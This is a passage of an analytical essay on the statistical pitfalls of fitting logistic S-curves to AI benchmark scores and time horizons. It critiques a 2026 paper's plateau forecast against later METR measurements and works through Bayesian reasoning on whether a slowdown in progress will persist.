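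Each new record in a frontier series comes from a different model that has answered the whole test from the beginning, so the series does not accumulate like a running total, even though it never falls.

Benchmark scores also lack the mechanism that produces logistic growth. Modis requires a "species" that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill. A farmer who does well with a new seed persuades the neighbours to plant it, but solving one benchmark question does not cause the others to be solved. AI development does have some feedback, because developers learn from each other's models and use AI to build more AI. It also has limits, such as money and computer chips. But nobody knows how much progress remains, so the ceiling L cannot be set from anything outside the scores.

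Modis also allows a forecaster who doesn't know the mechanism to argue that growth is logistic if the data already fit a large section of an S-curve well. However, a large section is rarely visible when someone wants to predict a slowdown.

Even diffusion researchers often doubt that the ceiling is fixed. Vitanov and Ausloos list several formulas for a growing number of potential adopters, and *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) surveys versions of the Bass model that include prices and successive generations of a product. These models are more realistic, but most need extra parameters that can't be estimated reliably from five or six yearly scores.

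### Why early data hardly reveal the ceiling

Two logistic curves with very different ceilings can begin almost identically. The curves below start at 1 with k = 1, and the last column shows pure exponential growth.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
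| 5 | 60.0 | 129.3 | 148.4 |
| 6 | 80.3 | 287.7 | 403.4 |

At time 2, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the value by only 6%. A forecaster doesn't know k exactly either, and a small change in k can hide most of that difference. If k is 0.97 instead of 1, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 passes through 2.6 and 6.9, almost the same values as the curve with a ceiling of 100.

In principle, three exact values are enough to calculate the ceiling. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are 1 divided by three equally spaced values, then

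1/L = (z₁·z₃ − z₂²)/(z₁ + z₃ − 2·z₂).

The unrounded values from the second column give the correct ceiling of 100. But if the third value is 2% too high, the ceiling is 347, and if it is 2% too low, the ceiling is 58. Few benchmark scores are accurate to within 3%, and a third value that is 3% too high makes 1/L negative, so no logistic curve with a ceiling passes through the points.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) give a more general argument in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. They write growth as y' = k·H(y)·y, where H is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. Early data, collected while H is still close to 1, contain a lot of information about k but very little about where H reaches zero. The logistic curve assumes that H is the straight line 1 − y/L, and without that assumption early values could not be used to estimate the ceiling L.

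With some other damping functions, early data contain no information about the ceiling. One example in the paper keeps H at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then lowers it to zero. Such curves with different ceilings are identical until the one with the lowest ceiling reaches half of it, so no amount of perfectly accurate data from before that point could distinguish them. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data will still get a ceiling, but it will come from the choice of formula.

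The same paper illustrates this with two simulated epidemics in which 10% of the population differs from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The two case curves match for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the early cases contain little information about the other 90%. Benchmarks may have a similar problem if their hardest questions require different skills from the questions models have solved so far.

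### Five noisy points from a known curve

Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation that resembles a short yearly series. They took a logistic curve with k = 1, a ceiling of 1 and its inflection at time 0, and sampled it at five equally spaced times from −5 to −1. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true k.

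These averages make the method look better than it is. The true values at the five times are about 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.27, so the typical error is at least as large as each of the first three. Sandberg and colleagues also began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The middle of that range is 1, the right answer, so uninformative data would also have given an average estimate of 1. A forecaster has only one trial, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

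### The inflection date that follows the analyst

According to Sandberg and colleagues, early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the latest value. Because a logistic curve has its inflection at half the ceiling, such a fit puts the inflection close to the present. A year later, the latest value is higher, so the fitted ceiling is too, and the inflection is again close to the present.

The series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on shows the effect without any noise. These are the squares of the year number. Their yearly gains keep rising, so they have no inflection and no ceiling. A forecaster who draws the logistic curve through the three latest values each year will nevertheless find both:

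| Year of the analysis | Latest value | Fitted ceiling | Fitted inflection date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 27.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 48.5 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 36 | 75.5 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 49 | 108.5 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 64 | 147.5 | 8.6 |

In every row, the slowdown seems to happen within about half a year of the analysis. The year 5 fit has a ceiling of 48.5, which the series passes two years later.

Percentage growth in this series falls from 78% in year 4 to 31% in year 8, and a logistic curve can fit that decline only as the approach to a ceiling. Many kinds of growth have falling percentage rates but no limit, so an inflection date near the present is weak evidence that growth is about to slow.

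Sandberg and colleagues found the same drift in a simulated epidemic. Until the true inflection at about day 20, the fitted inflection date moved later along with the forecast date. Predictions of "peak oil" are a loose parallel, since not all of them came from fitting S-curves. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have kept announcing an imminent world peak since then, while production has continued to rise.

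This drift matters especially for AI forecasts, because people often mainly want to know when the slowdown will come. In 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons, and later scores can be used to check the inflection date they found.

### A bias towards low ceilings

Modis, who estimates he has fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves, warns that fitting programs generally make the curve flatten as early and as low as their constraints allow. Larger errors in the data make this bias worse. He compensates by fitting each curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

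Part of this bias probably comes from how software and analysts handle series without a clear ceiling. In the three-value example above, an upward error of 3% left the curve with no ceiling. If the software caps L, or the analyst discards such results as failed fits, the resulting estimates are too low on average.

A logistic forecast can be far too low even for an epidemic, which should suit the curve because infection spreads by contact and the population is known. A July 2020 paper cited by Sandberg and colleagues predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the real number was at least ten times as high.

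One recommendation is to treat a ceiling estimated before the inflection as a lower bound. However, if growth is damped strongly at first and less later, the estimate could be an upper bound instead.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis and his colleague Alain Debecker measured the errors in fitted logistic curves. They fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the errors in the data and how much of the curve the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%.

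This is the best evidence for logistic forecasts, but its conditions are hard to meet. The simulated data came from S-curves, so the rule doesn't account for the risk that the real process has a different shape. Forecasters also can't tell whether the data cover half the curve unless they already know the ceiling. A series that has reached 40 is halfway to a ceiling of 80 but only a tenth of the way to a ceiling of 400.

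A logistic fit can also predict far too much growth. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared S-curves with ARIMA, a standard method that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors, in forecasting the monthly number of new papers in 148 subject areas of an online research archive. The median errors were similar, at 36% for S-curves and 38% for ARIMA, but the mean errors were 985% and 50%, because a few of the S-curve forecasts were extremely inaccurate. In subjects that had not yet grown much, the fitted curve predicted a burst of exponential growth just after the last data point. The same mistake could easily occur on a hard benchmark where scores have barely risen yet.

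### Too many curves for five points

A logistic curve has three parameters, so fitting it to five yearly values leaves two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. The 95% interval for the noise's standard deviation then runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it, so error bars that depend on this estimate are nearly useless.

A close fit is not reassuring either, because a logistic curve can fit closely even when it is the wrong formula. The curve with a ceiling of 48.5 in the table of squares explains more than 99% of the variation in 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. A logistic curve will explain a high share of the variation in almost any smooth rising series.

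Other S-shaped formulas can fit the same data and give very different ceilings. The Gompertz curve, y = L·exp(−α·e^(−βt)), rises quickly and then levels off slowly, with its inflection at 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%. For example, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve can both pass exactly through yearly values of 10, 20 and 35 on a measure with no known maximum, but the logistic ceiling is 80 and the Gompertz ceiling is 365. Their forecasts for the next year are 52 and 55, too close for one more noisy value to separate them. A year later the forecasts are 65 and 79, and by then the logistic curve is well past its inflection.

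Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, studied how to choose a growth model. They collected 29 models from the literature and divided them into three classes by when their inflection occurs. Using simulated data, they found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than to pick the best one. Combined forecasts from several models tended to be more accurate than forecasts from individual models.

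For a yearly AI series, even the class of curve is uncertain, because it depends on the timing of an inflection that may not have happened. Combining a logistic and a Gompertz curve would not help much if the series has no ceiling, since both curves assume one. A combination should therefore include at least one curve without a ceiling, such as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

### Ceilings that belong to the test

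On a single benchmark, the fitted ceiling describes the test, and AI can keep improving after models reach it.

The inflection date also depends on the benchmark. In the model behind the ECI, if capability rises by a constant g points a year, the score on a benchmark with slope α follows an exact logistic curve over time, with a growth rate of k = α·g. The inflection comes when capability reaches the benchmark's difficulty. After that, score gains slow even though capability keeps rising at the same rate.

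The growth rate, k, also combines the pace of AI progress with the slope of the test. At 14 ECI points a year, k would be about 1.1 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI, entirely because the tests have different slopes. A reader comparing the two fits could wrongly conclude that AI was improving more than twice as fast at visual puzzles as at machine-learning tasks.

The ECI has no maximum, but its zero is arbitrary, and a logistic curve starts from zero. The curve through the year-end records of 126.2, 142.7 and 155.1 has a ceiling of about 180. Subtracting 100 from every score before fitting would lower that ceiling to about 166 on the original scale, even though the models would be the same. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 166 by September 2026.

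Time horizons have a natural zero, since a task can't take negative time. But they have no natural maximum, so the ceiling of a logistic curve would have to be estimated from the data alone. Taking the logarithm of the horizon first makes the zero arbitrary, because the logarithm of a one-minute horizon is zero if it is measured in minutes and negative if it is measured in hours.

### New methods and successive curves

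Even if improvements from one method of building AI level off along an S-curve, another method may take over. In diffusion research, Modis describes a cascade of S-curves as new products replace old ones. Vitanov and Ausloos report that Derek Price, a pioneer in measuring the growth of science, similarly thought that growth slows when ideas are exhausted and resumes when a new trend emerges.

In the extended ECI series, for example, the record rose quickly until March 2022 and then slowly for almost two years. An S-curve fitted to these records in March 2024 would have flattened just above the latest score, about 126. By the end of that year, o1 had scored 142. A forecaster could have been right that the older approach was slowing and still have badly underestimated how high the record would go.

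Modis answers this objection by arguing that a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period of the data. If competitors launched powerful products several times in that period, the curve already allows for more of them. This is reasonable for a market with dozens of launches. But a short AI series may contain only one change as large as the arrival of reasoning models, or none, so it gives little idea of how often such changes happen.

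Fitting the sum of two logistic curves does not solve the problem, because five yearly values cannot determine its six parameters. Petropoulos and colleagues show two S-shaped steps in daily COVID-19 infections in most of the United States between March and July 2020. Both steps were visible in the daily data after they had happened, but the date and size of the second could not be inferred from the first.

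### Where a logistic curve does help

These objections do not apply when the logistic function is used to link a model's ability to its score. The curve then describes how the score depends on ability, and using it requires no assumption about how AI improves over time.

A logistic curve over time can also be useful if the ceiling is known. It then has only two parameters, and can be fitted by drawing a straight line through the logits. The fitted curve can be used, for example, to predict when a benchmark will need replacing. If the best score is 60% and rises by one logit a year, it will reach 90% in 1.8 years with a ceiling of 100%, or in 2.8 years with a ceiling of 93%. The ceiling has to be known quite accurately, because a few faulty questions that lower it by seven points add a year to the forecast.

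Estimating the ceiling from the data sometimes works too, at least for the spread of technologies. *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, a review by Meade and Islam, concludes that forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated this way are hard to beat. Glavackij and colleagues got better results when they gave the S-curve more history. On a small test set, its mean percentage error fell from 5,876% with the first third of each series to 35% with the first two thirds, while ARIMA's fell from 60% to 50%.

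One reason for the improvement is that the data carry different information as growth slows. Sandberg and colleagues describe an analysis of a growth model in which early observations were sensitive to the growth rate k but not to the ceiling L, and the reverse was true after the inflection. A logistic fit therefore becomes more reliable once the series is well past its midpoint. By then the slowdown is usually visible in the scores, so the curve is more useful for estimating where growth will end than for detecting that it has slowed.

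### Checking a fit before using it

Suppose the best scores on a 100-question benchmark over five years are 8%, 15%, 27%, 42% and 57%. The last two gains are both 15 points, and a logistic curve through the last three scores has a ceiling of 84%. A few calculations are enough to reject the conclusion that AI will never solve the remaining 16% of the questions.

Instead of letting the software choose one ceiling, the forecaster can fix several and fit a straight line to the logits for each:

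| Fixed ceiling | Largest miss in the five years | Inflection date | Forecast for year 6 | Forecast for year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 points | 3.4 | 63% | 67% |
| 80% | 0.3 points | 3.9 | 67% | 74% |
| 100% | 1.2 points | 4.5 | 73% | 85% |

The curve with a ceiling of 80% fits best, but the other two are within 1.4 points of every score. A score of around 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, so the data are compatible with all three curves. Their forecasts for year 7 span 18 points, and any forecast would have to cover that whole range to reflect the uncertainty.

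The curve through years 3 to 5 has a ceiling of 84%. Dropping the last point and using years 2 to 4 instead lowers the ceiling to 76%. A small change in the last score can move it even more. If the newest model had answered three more questions correctly and scored 60%, the ceiling would have been 121%, which is impossible.

Refitting at earlier dates is a harder test because it shows what the method would have predicted without the later scores. With data through year 3, the curve had a ceiling of 155% and an inflection at year 5.3. The inflection moved back to year 3.7 when year 4 was added, then forward to year 4.0 when year 5 was added. A trustworthy fit would have given nearly the same ceiling and inflection date each time. If the inflection date instead advances by about a year with each new year of data, this is probably the drift that Sandberg and colleagues describe.

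The last comparison is with steady progress, which for a test with a known ceiling means a straight line on the logit scale. With a ceiling of 100%, the yearly gains in this example are 0.71, 0.74, 0.67 and 0.60 logits. The last two gains each have a standard error of up to about 0.3 logits, so the small decline in gains at the end could easily be noise.

For a measure without a known ceiling, the alternative to a logistic curve is a straight line fitted to the ECI scores or to the logarithms of the time horizons. The forecaster can test both on past data, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves. If the logistic curve doesn't predict the later scores better than the line, its ceiling and inflection date should not go into a forecast.

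## A logistic fit to AI time horizons and what happened next

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had already passed its inflection point. They used 15 models that METR had labelled as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025. METR's later measurements can be used to check the fit.

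The curve had three parameters:

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂),

where h is the time horizon in minutes, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. Ge and colleagues chose the parameters that gave the smallest mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the curve and the measured horizons. The inflection came out at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve in its original paper, but had found an inflection far in the future.

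The mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Both figures are in-sample, so they measure how well each curve fits the data used to draw it. Ge and colleagues thought an in-sample comparison was unavoidable with so few AI models.

They also wrote that they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to establish a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The paper later became a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract keeps the disclaimer about rigor and the claim that the inflection has passed, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

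### A second model with two S-curves

A single logistic curve doesn't explain why growth should slow. Ge and colleagues therefore proposed a second model, in which reasoning is a separate technology that multiplies the abilities of a base model:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d)).

Here b(d) is the ability of base models released at date d, and r(d) is the quality of their reasoning, which is set to zero for models without it. Both are S-curves, so one can keep the product growing after the other has flattened. Ge and colleagues proved, for a simplified version, that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection and then levels off.

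The fitted inflection was 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is an assumption of the model, because the model has no third technology to take over from reasoning. They leave the question of whether another breakthrough of that size will come to experts in the field.

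The researchers also tried exponentials in place of the two S-curves, and the mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875. This difference must partly reflect how they fitted each curve, so it is weaker evidence against exponential growth than it looks. The exponential version can reproduce METR's simple exponential almost exactly if γ₂ is tiny, and METR's curve had an error of only 340, so the more flexible version shouldn't fit eight times worse.

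Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, and the single logistic curve to horizons in minutes. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues then compared all the models by squared error in minutes, and they acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair.

### The ceiling and the models that passed it

The paper doesn't give the ceiling, but a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. The inflection date falls between the releases of o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, with 109. The curve was therefore probably near 100 minutes then, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200 minutes.

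| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Task suite | Multiple of a 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit | November 2025 | 173 minutes (81–411) | Old | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | Old | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured again | January 2026 | 320 minutes (170–729) | New | 1.6 |
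| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3–66) | New | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | New | 4.8 or more |

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. The old-suite estimate is above the curve's ceiling, but its interval extends below 200 minutes, so this one model's result isn't enough to refute the curve.

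Claude Opus 4.5's result removes most of the reason for fitting a ceiling. On a logistic curve, percentage growth over equal intervals must keep falling. The horizon rose by 47% from o3 to GPT-5 and by 25% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with just under four months between releases each time. If the series ends with Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the second increase is 109%. If it ends with the average of the two November models, the increase is 67%. Both figures are above 47%, so the apparent slowdown depended on which November model was used as the last point.

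The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 has to allow for METR's change of task suite. According to METR (2026), the new tasks raised o3's estimated horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the larger percentage gives about 5.2 hours, still just below the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore very probably exceeded the ceiling, but by an uncertain amount. The estimate for Mythos Preview also suggests that the ceiling was too low, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

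Opus 4.6 was also far above the exponential trend that Ge and colleagues were disputing. Starting from a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubling every 196 days, that trend would put the best model in February 2026 at just under four hours, or about six hours after adding 55% for the new tasks. METR's estimate was twice that, so it fits neither the plateau nor the original seven-month doubling time particularly well. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

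### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models almost entirely determine the fit. Suppose a curve predicts twice the true horizon for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The squared error is 29 for GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the old tasks, and about 29,900 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, roughly a thousand times as much. When errors are measured in logarithms, both misses count equally.

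The early models hardly constrain a curve fitted to horizons in minutes. The six oldest, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, all had horizons under ten minutes. Predicting a horizon of zero for all six would add only about 12 to the mean squared error for the 15 models, whereas on a logarithmic scale the error would be infinite.

The logistic curve has this problem in a milder form. If its ceiling is 200 minutes and it passes close to the models from late 2024 and early 2025, it puts GPT-4's horizon at less than half a minute. That is too low by a factor of more than ten, but the difference is only about five minutes, no larger than the curve's typical error. The fit therefore provides little evidence that AI progress since 2019 has followed an S-curve.

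The exponential's mean squared error of 340 is also less damaging than it looks. The squared errors for the 15 models total about 5,100 squared minutes, which a single 71-minute miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would produce even if the curve fitted the other 14 perfectly. Such a miss would be within measurement error, since METR's interval for that model extends 92 minutes below the estimate and 238 above it.

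Logarithmic errors are better than errors in minutes for finding the shape of the trend because they more closely match the uncertainty in the measurements. METR's interval for GPT-4 runs from about half to twice the estimate, and the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is similar in proportion but 42 times as wide in minutes. A fit in minutes therefore gives the most influence to the least precisely measured values. Errors in minutes still make sense for someone who needs to predict the next horizon in minutes and would lose more from a large absolute miss.

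A logarithmic scale also has a weakness, because doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new estimates predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's did.

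Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models was therefore easier than it appears on METR's chart. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the results were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons after rescaling. The logarithm of the horizon thus seems a reasonable scale for ability over the current range as a whole.

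They warn that the relationship may not hold for longer tasks. If difficulty rises steeply beyond 30 hours, for example, horizons could grow more slowly even if ability kept improving at the same rate. A logistic curve would probably fit that flattening well, but the flattening would reflect the choice of tasks.

### Alexander's criticism

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The runners-up were forecasts that solar installation would level off and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilise. Alexander reproduced another commentator's chart, which showed the next AI model after the analysis far above the fitted curve. He accepted that exponential growth must end eventually, but argued that it won't necessarily end when someone analyses it.

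He asks anyone who predicts a plateau either to model what drives AI progress, including data centre growth and better algorithms, or to use a general rule for how long trends last. Ge and colleagues partly do the first by separating base models from reasoning. But their S-curves depend only on release dates, so the model includes nothing about money, chips or research that could explain when progress will slow.

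Alexander was somewhat unfair to call the plateau a prediction, given the paper's disclaimer. But Ge and colleagues did more than present a possibility. They wrote that the data did not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", and repeated this in the ICML abstract. They do not seem to have replied to Alexander publicly. They also wrote that later data should decide which models forecast best, and the single logistic curve did badly by that standard.

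### Four curves that fit about equally well

Rejecting a ceiling of about 200 minutes still leaves many possible curves. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) tested four of them using a Bayesian version of item response theory, the method behind the ECI. Unlike METR's method, the analysis allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

Each curve shows ability over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon. The dates below are the average estimates, with 95% intervals, for when AI will complete half the tasks of a given length. The longer threshold, 125 years of human work, is a suggested requirement for a fully automated coder.

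| Ability over time | Growth in time horizons | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | Faster than exponential, as fitted | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
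| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The four curves had nearly the same estimated accuracy at predicting results left out of the fit. Their scores differed by at most about 6 points on the newer data, and by about 3 with METR's older models included. But the linear and quadratic forecasts are ten months apart for one-month tasks and more than two and a half years apart for 125-year tasks, and the saturating curve almost never reaches either task length.

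This accuracy test leaves out one observation at a time, so it mainly checks how well a curve describes the period already covered. It can't show which curve will predict best years later. The stated intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact, although many are estimates.

The saturating curve here differs from the one that Ge and colleagues fitted because its ceiling is on ability, and so on the logarithm of the time horizon. This means it can plateau far above 200 minutes. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview rule out a plateau at 200 minutes but are compatible with a higher one, such as several days.

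In a follow-up comment, Korenblit found that two joined lines also fit the data, with a break in early 2024, close to the date of the break in the ECI. The slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. Weighting the models by predictive accuracy gave the broken line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%. Korenblit called this a lean rather than a clear win, because the two fit almost equally well.

The required success rate can shift a forecast as much as the choice of curve. Under the linear curve, AI would complete half of a random selection of one-month tasks in September 2028 and 80% in October 2030. The size of this gap is disputed. The reanalysis estimated far shorter 80% horizons than METR did, but a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the difference came from how the two analyses treated tasks without measured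 human times.

### Newer measurements

The two-part model from Ge and colleagues is harder to judge than their single logistic curve, because its forecast differs from METR's only after July 2026. METR's original chart ended with Mythos Preview in May, too early to test the predicted plateau.

METR published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title also includes the phrase "getting harder to measure", referring to these capabilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This counts against a general plateau, at least on tasks whose results a computer can check.

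Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results can't show whether progress is slowing, because they measure ability at only one point in time.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports on another METR study from that month, which found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These scores include unreleased models, so they don't belong in the same frontier series as the public models on METR's chart.

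Some evidence from outside benchmarks also points to slower growth. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, and the tasks differ from METR's, so this doesn't support the 200-minute ceiling. But it is a good reason not to extend METR's exponential to research work in general.

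## Judging whether a slowdown will last

One year of slow progress could be a temporary lull or the start of a lasting slowdown, since either would produce the same result that year. A statistical test on the series can at best show that the slow year was more than noise. To judge whether the slow pace will continue, a forecaster needs prior probabilities, evidence from outside the series, or another year of data.

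### Three explanations for a low year

Suppose a benchmark normally gains 15 points a year, and a forecaster assigns illustrative probabilities to three possibilities. There is a 75% chance that nothing changes, a 10% chance of a one-year lull in which the expected gain drops to 7.5 points and then recovers, and a 15% chance that the expected gain drops to 7.5 points for good. In each case, actual gains vary independently from year to year, following a bell curve around the expected gain with a standard deviation of 3 points.

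The next gain is 8 points. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by how likely that explanation made the result, then scales the products to add up to 100%. For a bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the expected gain in standard deviations. A gain of 8 is 2.33 standard deviations from 15 and 0.17 from 7.5, so the relative likelihoods are 0.066 and 0.986. The products are 0.049 for no change, 0.099 for a lull and 0.148 for a lasting halving, which scale to 17%, 33% and 50%.

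The table continues the calculation for a second year, then repeats it with a standard deviation of 5.

| Gains so far | No change (SD 3) | Lull (SD 3) | Lasting halving (SD 3) | No change (SD 5) | Lull (SD 5) | Lasting halving (SD 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 10% | 15% | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| 8 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 8, then 8 | 2% | 4% | 94% | 36% | 13% | 51% |
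| 8, then 15 | 32% | 64% | 4% | 66% | 23% | 11% |

The first low year more than triples the probability of each kind of slowdown, but the odds between them remain 2 to 3, so the difference in their probabilities still comes only from the prior. If the forecaster had started with 20% for a lull and 5% for a lasting halving, the same gain of 8 would have raised these to 67% and 17%.

The two explanations predict different gains only from the second year, and with a standard deviation of 3, that year's gain is nearly enough to decide between them. However, the 94% probability of a lasting halving assumes that a lull lasts exactly one year. If the forecaster splits the 10% probability of a lull equally between one-year and two-year lulls, two gains of 8 bring the probability of a lasting halving to only 73%, with 24% for a two-year lull. Two-year lulls may well happen. In the extended ECI series,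 the record rose by only about 4 points a year for almost two years after March 2022, and then sped up.

The noise estimate matters as much as the prior. With a standard deviation of 5, "no change" is still the most likely explanation after one low year, and the probability of a lasting halving is only about 50% after two. Both this value and the earlier one are realistic for the ECI, where the noise estimate depends heavily on whether o1 came out before or after New Year. With a standard deviation of 7, which matches the noise in transistor costs around their trend, a gain of 8 raises the probability of a lasting halving only from 15% to 21%.

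### Where the prior comes from

For people who don't know what drives a trend, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer probably comes across a trend at an ordinary moment in its life, and not just before its end. If every moment is equally likely, the share of the trend's life that has already passed could be anything from 0 to 1. A trend of age T then ends within the next t years with probability

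t/(T + t).

When t equals T, this probability is 50%, so the median remaining life is the trend's current age. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. The chance that it ends within two years of that date is 2/9, or 22%.

If the trend is dated instead from the estimated break in the ECI in April 2024, it was just over two years old in May 2026 and the chance was 49%. By mid-November 2026 the chance had fallen to 43%, because under this rule a trend is less likely to end the longer it has lasted.

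The right starting date depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. If the ECI's growth halved from 15 points a year to 7.5, it would return to roughly its pace before April 2024. That would end the trend that began in 2024, but not the one that began in 2019, which already includes years at the slower rate. The 22% is therefore the chance that the rapid progress since 2019 ends, while the 49% is the chance of any change in the present pace, including a further acceleration. Over one year from November 2026, the later starting date gives a 28% chance of a change. If half of such changes are slowdowns, which is a guess, the chance of a slowdown is 14%.

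The rule also assumes that the observer looks at the trend at a random moment, but people usually start asking about a slowdown after a disappointing release. A forecaster should therefore set the prior before the low year, or the same bad news will count twice. Alexander recommends the rule only "in conditions of true ignorance", which would exclude, for example, an engineer forecasting the airspeed record who had already worked out how fast a ramjet can fly.

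### Other benchmarks and other developers

A second benchmark can show that a slowdown is real, but not that it will last. Suppose an unrelated test with the same normal gain and the same noise also rises by only 8 points in the same year. With a standard deviation of 3, the probability of no change falls from 17% to about 1%. The probability of a lull rises to 39% and that of a lasting halving to 59%, but their ratio is still 2 to 3. A second low year on the original benchmark would have raised the probability of a lasting halving to 94%, so waiting a year is much more informative than checking another test. If the two benchmarks share questions or subject matter, the second result adds even less.

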